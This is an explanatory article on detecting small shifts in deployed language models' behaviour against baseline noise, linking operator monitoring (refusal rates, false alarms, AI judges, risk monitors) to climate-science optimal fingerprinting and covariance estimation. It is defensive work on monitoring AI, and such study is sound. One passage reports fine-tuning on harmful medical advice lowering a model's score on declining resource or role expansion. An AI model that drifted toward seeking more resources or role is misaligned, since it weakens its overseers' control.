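# Early detection of shifts in a deployed model's behaviour against its baseline noise

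## What it means to detect a small change in a noisy system

A company that runs a language model for customers usually tracks a few daily figures on its behaviour, such as the share of requests it refuses, the length of its answers, how often it completes users' tasks, and the ratings users leave. These figures vary from day to day even when the model hasn't changed. The refusal rate may be 10.4% on Monday, 9.1% on Tuesday and 11.2% on Wednesday, because people ask different things each day and because the model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers. If an engineer replaces a piece of serving software on Thursday and this raises refusals by one percentage point, Thursday's figure will probably still be well inside the range the company has already seen.

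Statisticians call the problem of finding such a shift soon after it happens, without too many false alarms, sequential or quickest change detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators of deployed models face the same problem and should ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" instead of whether one answer is good. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten agencies for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The unsolved problems they list include how to set a baseline, how far a metric must stray before anyone acts, and how to detect gradual decline. Large developers have the problem too. In August 2025, faults in how Anthropic served its Claude models degraded some answers for weeks before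 the company found the causes.

### Basic terms

A *metric* is any number that the operator regularly computes from the system's behaviour, such as the daily refusal rate. The *baseline* is how the metrics behave over a period when the operator assumes the system is unchanged, such as the four weeks before the software replacement. *Baseline noise* is the variation that occurs without any change in the system, such as the difference in refusal rate between Monday and Wednesday. The *standard deviation* is the typical size of that variation. If the refusal rate averages 10% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, about two days in three fall between 9% and 11%, and about one in twenty falls outside 8% to 12%. *Correlation* is how closely two metrics move together. For example, ratings may tend to be higher on days when answers are longer, and an operator who treats the two metrics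 as separate evidence counts the same chance variation twice.

A *false alarm* is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed, sending engineers to look for a fault that does not exist. A *missed change* is a real shift that sets off no alarm, such as a permanent one-point rise in refusals. Because a monitor runs continuously, its operator also needs to know how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it detects real changes. The *average run length* is the mean time a monitor runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it is 100 days, the operator can expect three or four false alarms a year. The *detection delay* is the time from a real change to the alarm. If the software changes on Thursday and the alarm comes the following Wednesday, the delay is six days.

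Requiring more evidence before an alarm lengthens a monitor's average run length, but also its detection delay. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. The rise is invisible on a plot, but a CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence for a change as it arrives, raised an alarm 60 observations after the shift. When they halved the threshold, the chart gave a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was shorter than average by chance, since a standard approximation puts the average delay for such a small shift nearer 200 at the higher threshold. Some statisticians instead cap the probability of a false alarm, which is a stricter standard than a long average run length. This often lengthens the delay, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors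 for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

### The square-root rule

More data make smaller changes visible, but at a poor rate of exchange. Take the refusal rate of 10%. Each conversation scores 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not, and the standard deviation of that single score is 0.3. In an average over many independent conversations the chance excesses and shortfalls partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of conversations:

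- 900 conversations: 0.3 / 30 = 0.010, or one percentage point
- 3,600 conversations: 0.3 / 60 = 0.005, or half a point

Quadrupling the data halves the noise, and so halves the smallest change an operator can reliably detect. "Reliably" conventionally means that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the change 80% of the time. This requires a shift of 2.8 standard deviations, which is 2.8 points with 900 conversations. Detecting Thursday's one-point rise that reliably would take about 7,100 conversations, or eight days of traffic at 900 a day, even if the operator knew the baseline exactly.

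*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this kind of calculation to tests of language models. It recommends that anyone with a fixed number of questions work out the minimum detectable effect before deciding whether to run the test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured baseline noise by putting the same questions twice to each of 40 model configurations, changing nothing in between. On questions about self-interest (whether a model declines options that would expand its own resources or role), the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point difference in one such comparison is not evidence of drift.

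With 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, Kaplan could detect a drift as small as about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point drift would take 50 to 140 questions. Most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness, and only 2 to 16% came from the AI classifier that scored the answers. An operator in that position should therefore spend money on more questions before a better scorer.

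The rule assumes that measurements are independent, and in real metrics they often aren't. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics problem to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no lasting drift over the 6,930 answers, but daily and weekly rhythms made up about 20% of the variance in the averaged scores and by themselves moved the score by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thousands of answers collected on a Monday morning would therefore give a precise estimate of performance at that time, but it could differ from the average over the week. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers economise when their servers are busy, though they could not observe the servers, and one problem put to one model is weak evidence that rhythms of the same size occur elsewhere.

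Kaplan found a similar noise floor. Readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and asking more questions in a single session would not have removed that difference.

### Why a daily 5% test fails

A one-off comparison and a continuous monitor can have very different error rates even when they use the same test. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, to compare the week before the software replacement with the week after, but that chance grows with each test if the operator runs it every day and acts on the first alarm. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) gives the probability of at least one false alarm over *w* independent tests as 1 − 0.95^*w*, which is 30% after a week of daily tests, 79% after a month and 98.4%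 after 81 tests. The average run length, or mean time to the first false alarm, is 20 days. It drops to between five and six days if the operator runs a separate test on each of four uncorrelated metrics.

Tests that share data accumulate false alarms more slowly than tests on separate data, because today's result largely repeats yesterday's. When Ackerman and colleagues simulated 81 tests on a steadily growing sample, the probability of a false alarm was 23%, more than four times the nominal rate. Rolling windows can be far worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied what it describes as the industry's default procedure, a 5% test on a rolling window repeated at every new observation, to simulated streams in which nothing changed. The procedure gave false alarms on 75% of the streams built from one data set and 67% of those from another. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of 60 alarms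 came before the change, so the procedure seems quick only because it raises alarms so readily.

A drift threshold that ignores the amount of data can raise false alarms when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on data with no drift, using several common detectors. One was the population stability index, which compares the histogram of new data with that of a reference set and conventionally signals drift above 0.2, regardless of batch size. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than one day with 250. The danger is alarm fatigue, in which engineers learn to ignore the alerts or switch them off.

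One way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence at each check. An operator who will accept one false alarm a year from a daily test has to wait for a departure of about three standard deviations instead of two, and will miss more small changes. Singh also reports this trade-off from the simulation, but the tabulated false-alarm counts are identical with and without the stricter threshold, so the experiment only weakly supports it. Procedures designed for repeated checks do better. Li tested one whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator checks. On the first data set, it gave false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams and caught 97% of the changes.

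### What changed, and whether it matters

At best, an alarm establishes that something has changed. Climate scientists separate this claim from claims about causes, and their terms also suit the monitoring of deployed models. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, uses *detection* to mean demonstrating that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason. *Attribution* means establishing the most likely causes of the detected change, with a stated level of confidence. Later IPCC guidance gives, as an example of the standard for detection, a probability below 10% that internal variability alone produced the change.

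The cause of a detected change in a language model's scores can be hard to identify, because the measuring instrument is often another language model. If an AI judge scores every answer and the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. Li separates the cases with a fixed set of old answers that people have already rated. The current judge rescores these at regular intervals, and since changes in the product can't affect them, a shift in their scores points to the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on the first data set. With fewer old answers, scored less often, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs with an artificially harsher judge, although the monitor had raised an alarm in all 60.

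A change can be detectable but too small to matter. With a million conversations a day, the standard deviation of the refusal rate shrinks to 0.03 percentage points, so a rise of 0.1 points is easy to detect, although hardly any user would notice it. An alarm can instead be tied to a limit on harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the model's risk exceeds an allowed level. In a simulation with a small model that answers questions about images, harder prompts began to arrive at step 200, the true risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500. The delay was about 300 steps for an operator who wants to catch the first sign of trouble, or 220 for one who cares only about the limit.

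Findings of no drift need the same care. Kaplan reports each one with a bound on how large a drift could still be present, which is more useful than saying only that a test found nothing.

### Aiming at a pattern or looking everywhere

A monitor may also miss a change because it measures the wrong thing. The IPCC gives the example of global average rainfall, which may barely change under greenhouse warming even as rainfall changes across whole regions, because some latitudes should become wetter and others drier. Averages over a language model's metrics have the same weakness. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, further training on harmful medical advice lowered one model's score on self-interest by about 18 points, but the overall score across seven dimensions did not change. Li found that a monitor of average quality never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, however many answers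 the judge scored, while separate monitors for each topic did.

To see how large the effect is, suppose an operator tracks ten uncorrelated metrics, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the *signal-to-noise ratio* of three monitors, which is the shift in each monitor's statistic divided by that statistic's standard deviation at baseline.

| Monitor | Metric 1 shifts by 3 | Metric 7 shifts by 3 | All ten shift by 1 |
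|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 alone | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Sum of the ten squared departures | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The average is a specialised monitor, good at detecting a change that moves every metric the same way but poor at detecting one concentrated in a few metrics. The sum of squares is a *broad test*, which assumes no particular pattern and responds to a departure in any direction. It does best of the three when metric 7 shifts, a change neither of the others is designed to detect, and comes second in the other two cases. It becomes weaker as the operator adds metrics, because each one adds noise. With a hundred metrics, its ratio is only 0.6 when a single metric shifts by 3.

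An operator can aim a monitor at an expected pattern of change or use a broader test. The aimed monitor can detect a small change of the expected kind early, but may have little chance of detecting others. The broader test has some chance of detecting any change, but less chance of detecting a particular one than a monitor aimed at it. For example, an operator who believes that a faulty update would shorten answers and lower task success can give those metrics the most weight, and climate science has a formula for choosing the best weights. The monitor may then miss a fault that instead raises refusals. The operator can also run both monitors side by side, but they must share one limit on false alarms, which makes each somewhat less sensitive than it would be alone.

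## Climate science: weighting observations by the predicted pattern of warming

Klaus Hasselmann, a German climate scientist who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, published a first version of the formula in 1979. His *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (1993) extended it to changes that develop over time.

Temperatures vary from year to year and decade to decade without any outside cause, because the ocean and the atmosphere exchange heat irregularly. Climate models predict that greenhouse gases will add a pattern of warming on top of this variation. When Hasselmann took up the problem of detecting it, many researchers were looking for the single index that would show the warming first, such as global mean temperature, sea ice extent or deep ocean temperature. Hasselmann instead assumed that every measurement contains some information about the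 warming, though some are much noisier than others, and looked for the weighted sum of all the measurements that best separates the warming from the noise.

Hegerl and North (1997), in *Comparison of Statistically Optimal Approaches to Detecting Anthropogenic Climate Change*, point out that engineers had solved a similar problem for radio and radar. Someone who knows the shape of the expected signal and the structure of the noise can suppress the noise selectively and detect a fainter signal. Two other climate researchers, T. L. Bell and Gerald North, reached the same result by different routes. Bell looked for the best weighted average of temperatures, and North designed a filter that passes the signal and blocks as much noise as possible. Hegerl and North showed that all three methods share the same core.

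### Why testing everything at once fails

A global grid of 5-degree by 5-degree boxes has 2,592 of them. Suppose the noise in each box is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the warming, spread over all the boxes, has a total size of 3 (the square root of the sum of its squared shifts). A broad test adds up the squared departures in all the boxes. Noise alone contributes 2,592 to this sum on average, with a standard deviation of 72, and the warming adds 9. The signal-to-noise ratio is 9/72, or about 0.13, so the test is very unlikely to detect the warming.

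Someone who knows the pattern can ignore every departure that doesn't resemble it. The noise along that one direction has a standard deviation of 1 and the warming causes a shift of 3, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 however many boxes the grid has. Neighbouring boxes in the real climate vary together, so the effective number of independent boxes is far below 2,592, but searching without the pattern is still difficult for the same reason. Hasselmann compares that search to looking for a needle in a haystack, and relies on climate models to supply the pattern.

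### Deriving the weights

Let y be a list of *n* measurements, such as the temperature trend in each grid box over the past 30 years. Hasselmann assumes that

y = a g + noise

where g is the expected pattern, a is its unknown amplitude, and the noise averages zero and has covariance C. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each measurement (the square of its standard deviation), and the other entries describe how each pair of measurements varies together. The equation also assumes that warming simply adds to natural variability and doesn't alter it.

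The detector is a weighted sum of the measurements, d = f₁y₁ + f₂y₂ + … + fₙyₙ, or f'y for short. The best weights follow in a few steps:

1. Warming of amplitude a shifts d by a f'g.
2. Noise gives d a variance of f'Cf, which adds up the contributions of all the measurements and all the pairs.
3. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore R² = a² (f'g)² / (f'Cf).
4. Doubling all the weights doubles both the shift and the standard deviation, so R² stays the same. We can therefore fix f'g at 1 and look for the weights with the smallest variance f'Cf.
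5. At the minimum, no small adjustment that keeps f'g at 1 can lower the variance any further. This requires the gradient of the variance, 2Cf, to be proportional to the gradient of f'g, which is g. Ignoring the constant, Cf = g, and so f = C⁻¹g.
6. With these weights f'g and f'Cf both equal g'C⁻¹g, so R² = a² g'C⁻¹g. For a signal of unit amplitude, the squared ratio is g'C⁻¹g.

The last expression doesn't contain y, so a researcher can calculate how detectable a change would be before collecting any data on it. If g'C⁻¹g is 4, a change of amplitude 1 has a ratio of 2, and a change of amplitude 1.5 has a ratio of 3.

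The derivation doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed. Researchers usually add that assumption later, when they convert the ratio into a probability of a false alarm. Stationarity matters from the start, because the method applies C, which describes past noise, to the present.

### Why each measurement is divided by its variance

When the measurements are independent, the formula reduces to dividing each component of the expected pattern by the variance of its noise. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 degrees of warming over a tropical ocean, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, and 2 degrees over the Arctic, where the standard deviation is 1.5 degrees. The optimal weights are 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 for the ocean and 2/2.25 = 0.89 for the Arctic. The ocean gets 14 times the Arctic's weight, although it is predicted to warm only a quarter as much.

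| Detector | Shift | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Arctic alone | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sum of the two | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Expected pattern as weights (0.5 and 2) | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Optimal fingerprint (12.5 and 0.89) | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Weighting the observations by the expected pattern itself does worse here than using the ocean alone, because it puts most of the weight on the noisy Arctic.

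The formula divides by the variance, not the standard deviation, because it divides by the standard deviation twice. The first division makes all the measurements equally noisy and changes the expected shift in each from g to g divided by its standard deviation. The best weights for equally noisy, independent measurements are proportional to their expected shifts, so weighting the rescaled measurements divides them by the standard deviation again.

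Real climate measurements are correlated, so Hasselmann first expresses them in terms of *empirical orthogonal functions*, fixed spatial patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated under the climate's natural variability. He divides the expected pattern's component along each function by that function's variance, as in the example, and then converts the result back into a map. The map usually differs from the expected pattern because the division reduces the weight of the noisier functions. The two have the same shape only in special cases, such as when every function is equally noisy.

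In one application, the model predicted relatively little warming south of Greenland, and the optimal fingerprint had negative weights from there into northern Europe, so warming in that area lowered the detector's value. Negative weights can make sense when noise is correlated between regions, because subtracting some of one region's warming from the other's cancels part of a natural fluctuation that tends to warm both.

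The same reasoning applies to weighting observations over time. The best weights for detecting a steady trend are those of an ordinary regression line if the noise is independent from year to year. Hasselmann found that when the noise drifts slowly, so that it is similar in adjacent years, the weights shift towards the two ends of the record. If that similarity is strong enough, the best detector is the last value minus the first.

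### The link to regression

A researcher could also approach the problem as a regression and estimate the amplitude a by fitting the pattern g to the data. Ordinary least squares chooses the a that makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. This amounts to using g itself as the weights, and is best only if all the measurements are equally noisy and uncorrelated. *Generalised least squares* instead minimises

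(y − a g)' C⁻¹ (y − a g)

so that a mismatch of half a degree counts heavily where the climate is steady and lightly where it is erratic. The solution is

estimated a = g'C⁻¹y / g'C⁻¹g

The numerator is the detector d, and the denominator is a constant. Detecting the pattern with the optimal fingerprint is therefore the same as estimating the pattern's amplitude by generalised least squares and testing whether the estimate differs from zero. The variance of the estimate is 1 / g'C⁻¹g. Because the amplitude is estimated from the observations, the calculation can also correct a climate model that predicts the right pattern but the wrong strength.

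### Where the pattern and the noise come from

The method needs g and C, and climate scientists take both largely from simulations. *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis* (Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues, 1997) obtained g from *forced runs*, which fed estimated past and projected future emissions into a model of the ocean and atmosphere to simulate the years 1880 to 2049. One run included greenhouse gases only. Two others also included sulphate aerosols, particles from burning fuel that cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. The expected pattern was the leading pattern of change over the whole simulation, including the future, because the change up to the 1990s was too small to separate cleanly from the model's own noise.

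They estimated C from *control runs*, in which the same kind of model simulates centuries of climate with no change in greenhouse gases, sunlight or any other outside influence. All the variation in such a run is baseline noise. The real temperature record is a poor substitute because it is short and already contains some of the warming researchers want to detect. Hegerl and colleagues used four control runs of 611 to 1,000 years from different models, and the observed record since the 1850s after subtracting an estimate of the greenhouse signal.

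Even a thousand simulated years contain only 33 separate 30-year periods. A covariance table for 2,000 grid boxes has about two million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from so little data. The researchers reduced every map to the strengths of ten large-scale patterns, for which C has only 55 distinct entries. They used one control run to compute the weights and others to measure the detector's noise, because optimal weights partly fit chance fluctuations in the run that produced them, and testing them on the same run would understate the noise.

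According to Hegerl and colleagues, an error in the pattern g or in the C used for the weights makes the detector less sensitive but doesn't normally cause a false detection. Underestimating the noise when setting the threshold does cause false detections, and climate scientists have disputed how well they know that noise.

### Detecting the warming

In *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method*, Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues (1996) applied the formula to maps of surface temperature trends. They rejected the hypothesis that the latest 20-year and 30-year trends, both ending in 1994, were part of natural variability. The risk of error was below 2.5% for most estimates of that variability, but 5% for the estimate from one control run. A single extreme event, which the researchers considered questionable, dominated that run's variability.

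Strictly, this figure is the probability that natural variability alone would produce a trend so large. They also describe it as the probability that natural variability caused the warming, but that probability also depends on how plausible the other explanations were before the test.

In 1997 Hegerl and colleagues repeated the test with a pattern that included aerosols and with trends up to 1995. The 30-year trend was significant at the 97.5% level under every estimate of the noise. The detector had also crossed the threshold earlier in the century, when the greenhouse signal should still have been small. They suggest that this early warming came from an extreme natural fluctuation, with some help from greenhouse gases and perhaps a brighter sun. They also point out that testing the most recent 30 years is different from finding an unusual 30 years somewhere in a long record. Noise that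 exceeds a threshold 2.5% of the time will occasionally cross it in a long enough series, just as a daily test at the 5% level produces false alarms.

### Why the gain was modest

In the 1996 study, optimising the weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 30% in most cases. Under the square-root rule, collecting 21 to 69% more independent data would give the same improvement, which is useful but not dramatic. The results for 1997 were more mixed. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the latest 30-year trend for three sets of weights, with the detector's noise measured in four ways.

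| Noise measured from | Global mean | Expected pattern as weights | Optimal fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Hamburg model | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Princeton model (GFDL) | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Hadley Centre model | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Observations minus greenhouse signal | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The significance threshold was about 2.0 to 2.4, depending on the length of the noise record, so even the plain global mean would have exceeded it. The optimal fingerprint improved on the expected pattern by 30% with the Hadley Centre's noise but did worse with noise from two other models.

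Using the full expected pattern as weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 5%. This is partly because almost every region is expected to warm, so the global mean already captures most of the signal and averages out much of the regional noise. An optimal fingerprint helps more when the signal is weak or hidden in strongly structured noise. Hegerl and North report that the method showed its full potential in a search for the very faint effect of the 11-year solar cycle on surface temperatures. In Hasselmann's calculations for a steady trend, optimising gained nothing when the noise was independent from year to year, but in one case where the noise drifted slowly it multiplied the squared ratio by 3.5 (an 87% gain in the ratio itself).

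The noise also differed between models. Hegerl and colleagues computed the weights from an older Hamburg model, and directions with little noise in that model were sometimes noisy in the others. When they tested the seasons separately, optimising usually helped in summer and autumn but lowered the ratio in winter and spring. They suspected that the coarser models simulated winter storms badly. An optimal fingerprint is optimal only for the C used to compute it, so when C is doubtful, the simpler weights can be nearly as good or better.

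### Several patterns and the question of cause

A single fingerprint can detect a change but is poor at identifying its cause. The greenhouse pattern and the pattern with aerosols both include strong warming almost everywhere, and the correlation between the two maps was 0.93. Subtracting the global mean reduced it to 0.32. Any strong warming, whatever its cause, would therefore have set off either detector.

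Hasselmann's extension to several patterns deals with this by estimating their amplitudes together. With two patterns the model becomes

y = a g + b h + noise

where g could be the greenhouse pattern and h the aerosol pattern. Each pattern has its own optimal fingerprint, C⁻¹g or C⁻¹h, and generalised least squares finds the two amplitudes from a pair of equations:

- a (g'C⁻¹g) + b (g'C⁻¹h) = g'C⁻¹y
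- a (h'C⁻¹g) + b (h'C⁻¹h) = h'C⁻¹y

The term g'C⁻¹h measures how much the patterns overlap, given the noise. If it is zero, the equations separate and each amplitude comes from its own detector. If the patterns are almost the same, the two equations are nearly copies of each other, and a little noise can move a large part of the estimate from one cause to the other. Hegerl and colleagues made the overlap zero by using as h only the part of the aerosol pattern that was statistically independent of the greenhouse pattern. That part was mostly cooling in the northern mid-latitudes.

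To test an explanation, they compared the two amplitudes in the observations with the two that a simulation predicted. If the explanation was correct, noise in the observations and the simulation should account for any difference. They drew an ellipse that would contain 90% of the differences caused by noise and rejected the explanation if the observations fell outside it.

The result for 30-year trends in annual temperature depended on technical choices such as the number of patterns in the compressed data. The researchers therefore turned to 50-year summer trends, where they expected the effect of aerosols to be clearest, because aerosols reflect more sunlight in summer and their cooling effect had grown roughly steadily for 40 to 50 years. In the trend from 1946 to 1995, the aerosol component stood out from the noise in all the control runs, with signal-to-noise ratios of 2.5 to 4.2 in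 the three runs that were not used to set the weights. The observations agreed with the simulation that combined greenhouse gases and aerosols. They were inconsistent with greenhouse gases alone at the 95% level and, narrowly, with changes in sunlight alone at the 90% level.

Adding the second pattern lets in more noise, so a single fingerprint is still more powerful for detection. It also makes the conclusion more sensitive to errors in the models, since a wrong pattern only weakens detection, but it can lead to a false claim about the cause. The 1997 simulations left out the effect of aerosols on clouds, which was thought to be about as large as the effect they included, and the history of solar brightness was very uncertain. The method can compare only the explanations included in the analysis.

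Later work confirmed that similar patterns are hard to separate. The IPCC's *12.4.3 Optimal Fingerprint Methods*, part of its 2001 assessment, describes an analysis of summer trends from 1949 to 1998 that used fingerprints from two models. The analysis detected the effects of both greenhouse gases and aerosols with the Hamburg model's fingerprints, but only those of greenhouse gases with the Hadley Centre model's, because that model's two patterns were too highly correlated. It could detect a single combined human signal with either set.

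### Better measurements

Adding the right measurements can help far more than adjusting the weights. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature*, studied satellite records of temperature at different heights from 1986 to 2022. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer from about 15 to 50 kilometres up. Earlier pattern studies had used data only up to about 25 kilometres. Adding data from 25 to 50 kilometres raised the signal-to-noise ratio roughly fivefold, from 6.7–9.0 to 37–39.

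The upper layer cooled by 1 to 2 degrees over the period, and its natural variability over decades is small. Human influence cools every latitude, while natural fluctuations tend to cool some latitudes and warm others. Santer and colleagues estimated the noise from 4,050 years of control runs with nine models. The models simulated more cooling than the satellites recorded, but they would have to understate the stratosphere's natural variability by more than a factor of ten to overturn the detection.

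This study used the expected pattern as the weights, without correcting for noise, and including the noisier lower layers made the detector worse. The ratio was 49 for the upper layer alone and 37 to 39 for all the layers together. With optimal weights and an accurately known C, adding measurements can't lower the expected ratio, because the formula can give a useless measurement a weight of zero.

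*Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) estimates how early scientists could have detected human-caused climate change if they had had modern instruments and models in 1860. In the simulations, the cooling of the upper stratosphere was identifiable by about 1885, after 25 years of monitoring. With measurements from the northern mid-latitudes only, the date was 1894. Carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024 (*A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, Scientific American). The warming of the lower atmosphere emerged only in the second half of the 20th century, partly because it looks more like natural variability.

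*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026) describes a similar thought experiment in which monitoring starts in 1950. Human damage to the ozone layer would have become detectable in about 1959 in the upper stratosphere, in 1968 in the middle stratosphere and in 1976 in the lower stratosphere.

These dates depend on observers already knowing which pattern to look for and how the noise behaves. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald did not predict warming below and cooling above until 1967, and continuous satellite records of the upper stratosphere suitable for this kind of analysis begin in 1986.

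## The dispute over how well climate noise is known

The formula f = C⁻¹g gives the best weights only if C is known exactly. Climate scientists have to estimate C from control runs, and the proof doesn't account for errors in that estimate. Statisticians have since worked out how much these errors affect the results and how to limit the harm. In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick argued that the method's statistical basis is so faulty that its results mean very little.

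### What an estimated C does to the weights

Suppose ten measurements have independent noise, each with a variance of 1. Every direction (a weighted combination whose squared weights add up to 1) is then equally noisy. Over the 33 separate 30-year periods of a thousand-year control run, some directions will still vary less than others by chance. The quietest will typically have a sample variance of about 0.25 and the noisiest about 2.2. Because the formula divides by the variance, the quietest direction gets about four times the weight it should, and the noisiest gets less than half.

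If the noise is normally distributed, weights from *m* control periods for *n* measurements achieve on average

(m − n + 2) / (m + 1)

of the best possible squared signal-to-noise ratio. With 33 periods and ten measurements this is 74%, so the ratio itself falls by about 14%. That loss is comparable to the 10 to 30% that Hegerl and colleagues gained by optimising.

Measuring the detector's noise on the same control run would do more harm, raising the false alarm rate in this example from the intended 5% to about 16%. Hegerl and colleagues avoided this mistake.

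When there are more measurements than control periods, some directions don't vary at all in the control data, so the formula divides by zero and C has no inverse. This is usual in climate science. *Bayesian Quantification of Covariance Matrix Estimation Uncertainty in Optimal Fingerprinting* (Baugh and McKinnon, 2022) used 2,592 grid points but at most 66 control fields from any one climate model.

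### Ways to stabilise the estimate

The oldest remedy is to keep only the leading noise patterns, those that vary most in the control runs. This removes directions that look quiet by chance, but it also removes directions that really are quiet, where a small change would be easiest to see. The result can also depend heavily on how many patterns the researcher keeps. Even the leading pattern is uncertain. When Baugh and McKinnon repeatedly drew 13 of one model's 66 control fields at random, the first pattern differed noticeably from the one computed from all 66.

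*Shrinkage* keeps every direction but pulls the estimated variances closer together. In the simplest form, the researcher adds the same amount, λ, to the estimated variance in every direction. In the example above, the quietest direction gets almost nine times the weight of the noisiest, relative to the signal in each, although they should count equally. Adding λ = 1 reduces this to 2.5 times. The inverse always exists, because no direction has zero variance. As λ grows, the weights approach the expected pattern g, so the researcher decides how far to optimise by choosing λ.

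In 2004 the statisticians Ledoit and Wolf published a rule for choosing the amount of shrinkage that brings the estimate as close as possible to the true C. Ribes and colleagues introduced it to climate science in 2009. But the estimate closest to C doesn't necessarily give the best weights. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted each variance separately to minimise the uncertainty of the estimated amplitude (*Regularized Fingerprinting in Detection and Attribution of Climate Change with Weight Matrix*, 2020). Li and Li returned to the simple form and chose the λ that minimises the same uncertainty (*Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution*, 2025). They also derived a formula for the amplitude's error that accounts for errors in the estimated C.

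A Bayesian analysis treats the variances in C as unknown, so uncertainty about them widens the range of plausible amplitudes. Baugh and McKinnon combined this with fixed noise patterns that depend only on the geometry of a sphere. The first patterns are the global mean and a contrast between north and south, and later ones are steadily finer. The control runs are then needed only to estimate the strength of each pattern, but the researcher has to assume that the strengths of different patterns are uncorrelated.

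The newest remedy is the latent factor model in Li and Li (2026), *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*. It assumes that climate noise consists of a few dominant fluctuations, such as El Niño, plus independent noise of equal size in every direction. When control runs are scarce, the dominant fluctuations look stronger than they are, and the method corrects for this. It also allows the simulated noise to be stronger or weaker than the real noise by a constant factor.

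### How often the intervals are right

Researchers usually report an amplitude with a confidence interval, and claim a detection if the whole interval lies above zero. Nominal 95% intervals should contain the true amplitude 95% of the time. If they contain it less often (undercoverage), they are too narrow and false detections become more common.

In 2025 Li and Li tested several methods on simulated data with a true amplitude of 1. Each data set had 275 values, with 11 ten-year averages for each of 25 grid boxes. They drew between 50 and 400 control runs from the same noise and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the human influence on temperature when the signal was weak, with their average width in brackets.

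| Control runs | Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | Separate adjustment of each variance | Optimised λ and new error formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.0% (0.53) | 84.7% (0.55) | 93.2% (0.69) |
| 100 | 89.9% (0.47) | 97.0% (0.40) | 94.4% (0.45) |
| 200 | 96.2% (0.39) | 95.4% (0.26) | 95.4% (0.29) |
| 400 | 96.7% (0.30) | 94.0% (0.22) | 94.8% (0.23) |

With fifty control runs, which is typical of such studies, the two older methods missed the true amplitude three to four times as often as they should have, even though both already corrected for undercoverage.

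The new error formula improved coverage more than the new weights did. When Li and Li applied the formula to the Ledoit–Wolf weights, coverage with 50 runs was 94.6%. Optimising λ reduced the typical error of the estimate by only 1% with 50 runs, and by 17% with 100 or 200. Adding control runs reduced the error far more, from 0.18 with 50 runs to 0.05 with 400.

The 2026 experiments used 90% intervals, 260 or 520 measurements and 100 to 400 control runs. Coverage fell as low as 80% when Li and Li left out the correction for overstated fluctuations, and stayed between 86% and 92% when they included it. The 2025 method's intervals contained the true value about as often but were 3 to 8% wider. The simulated noise had exactly the structure that the latent factor model assumes, so the 2026 method's small advantage may not carry over to the real climate.

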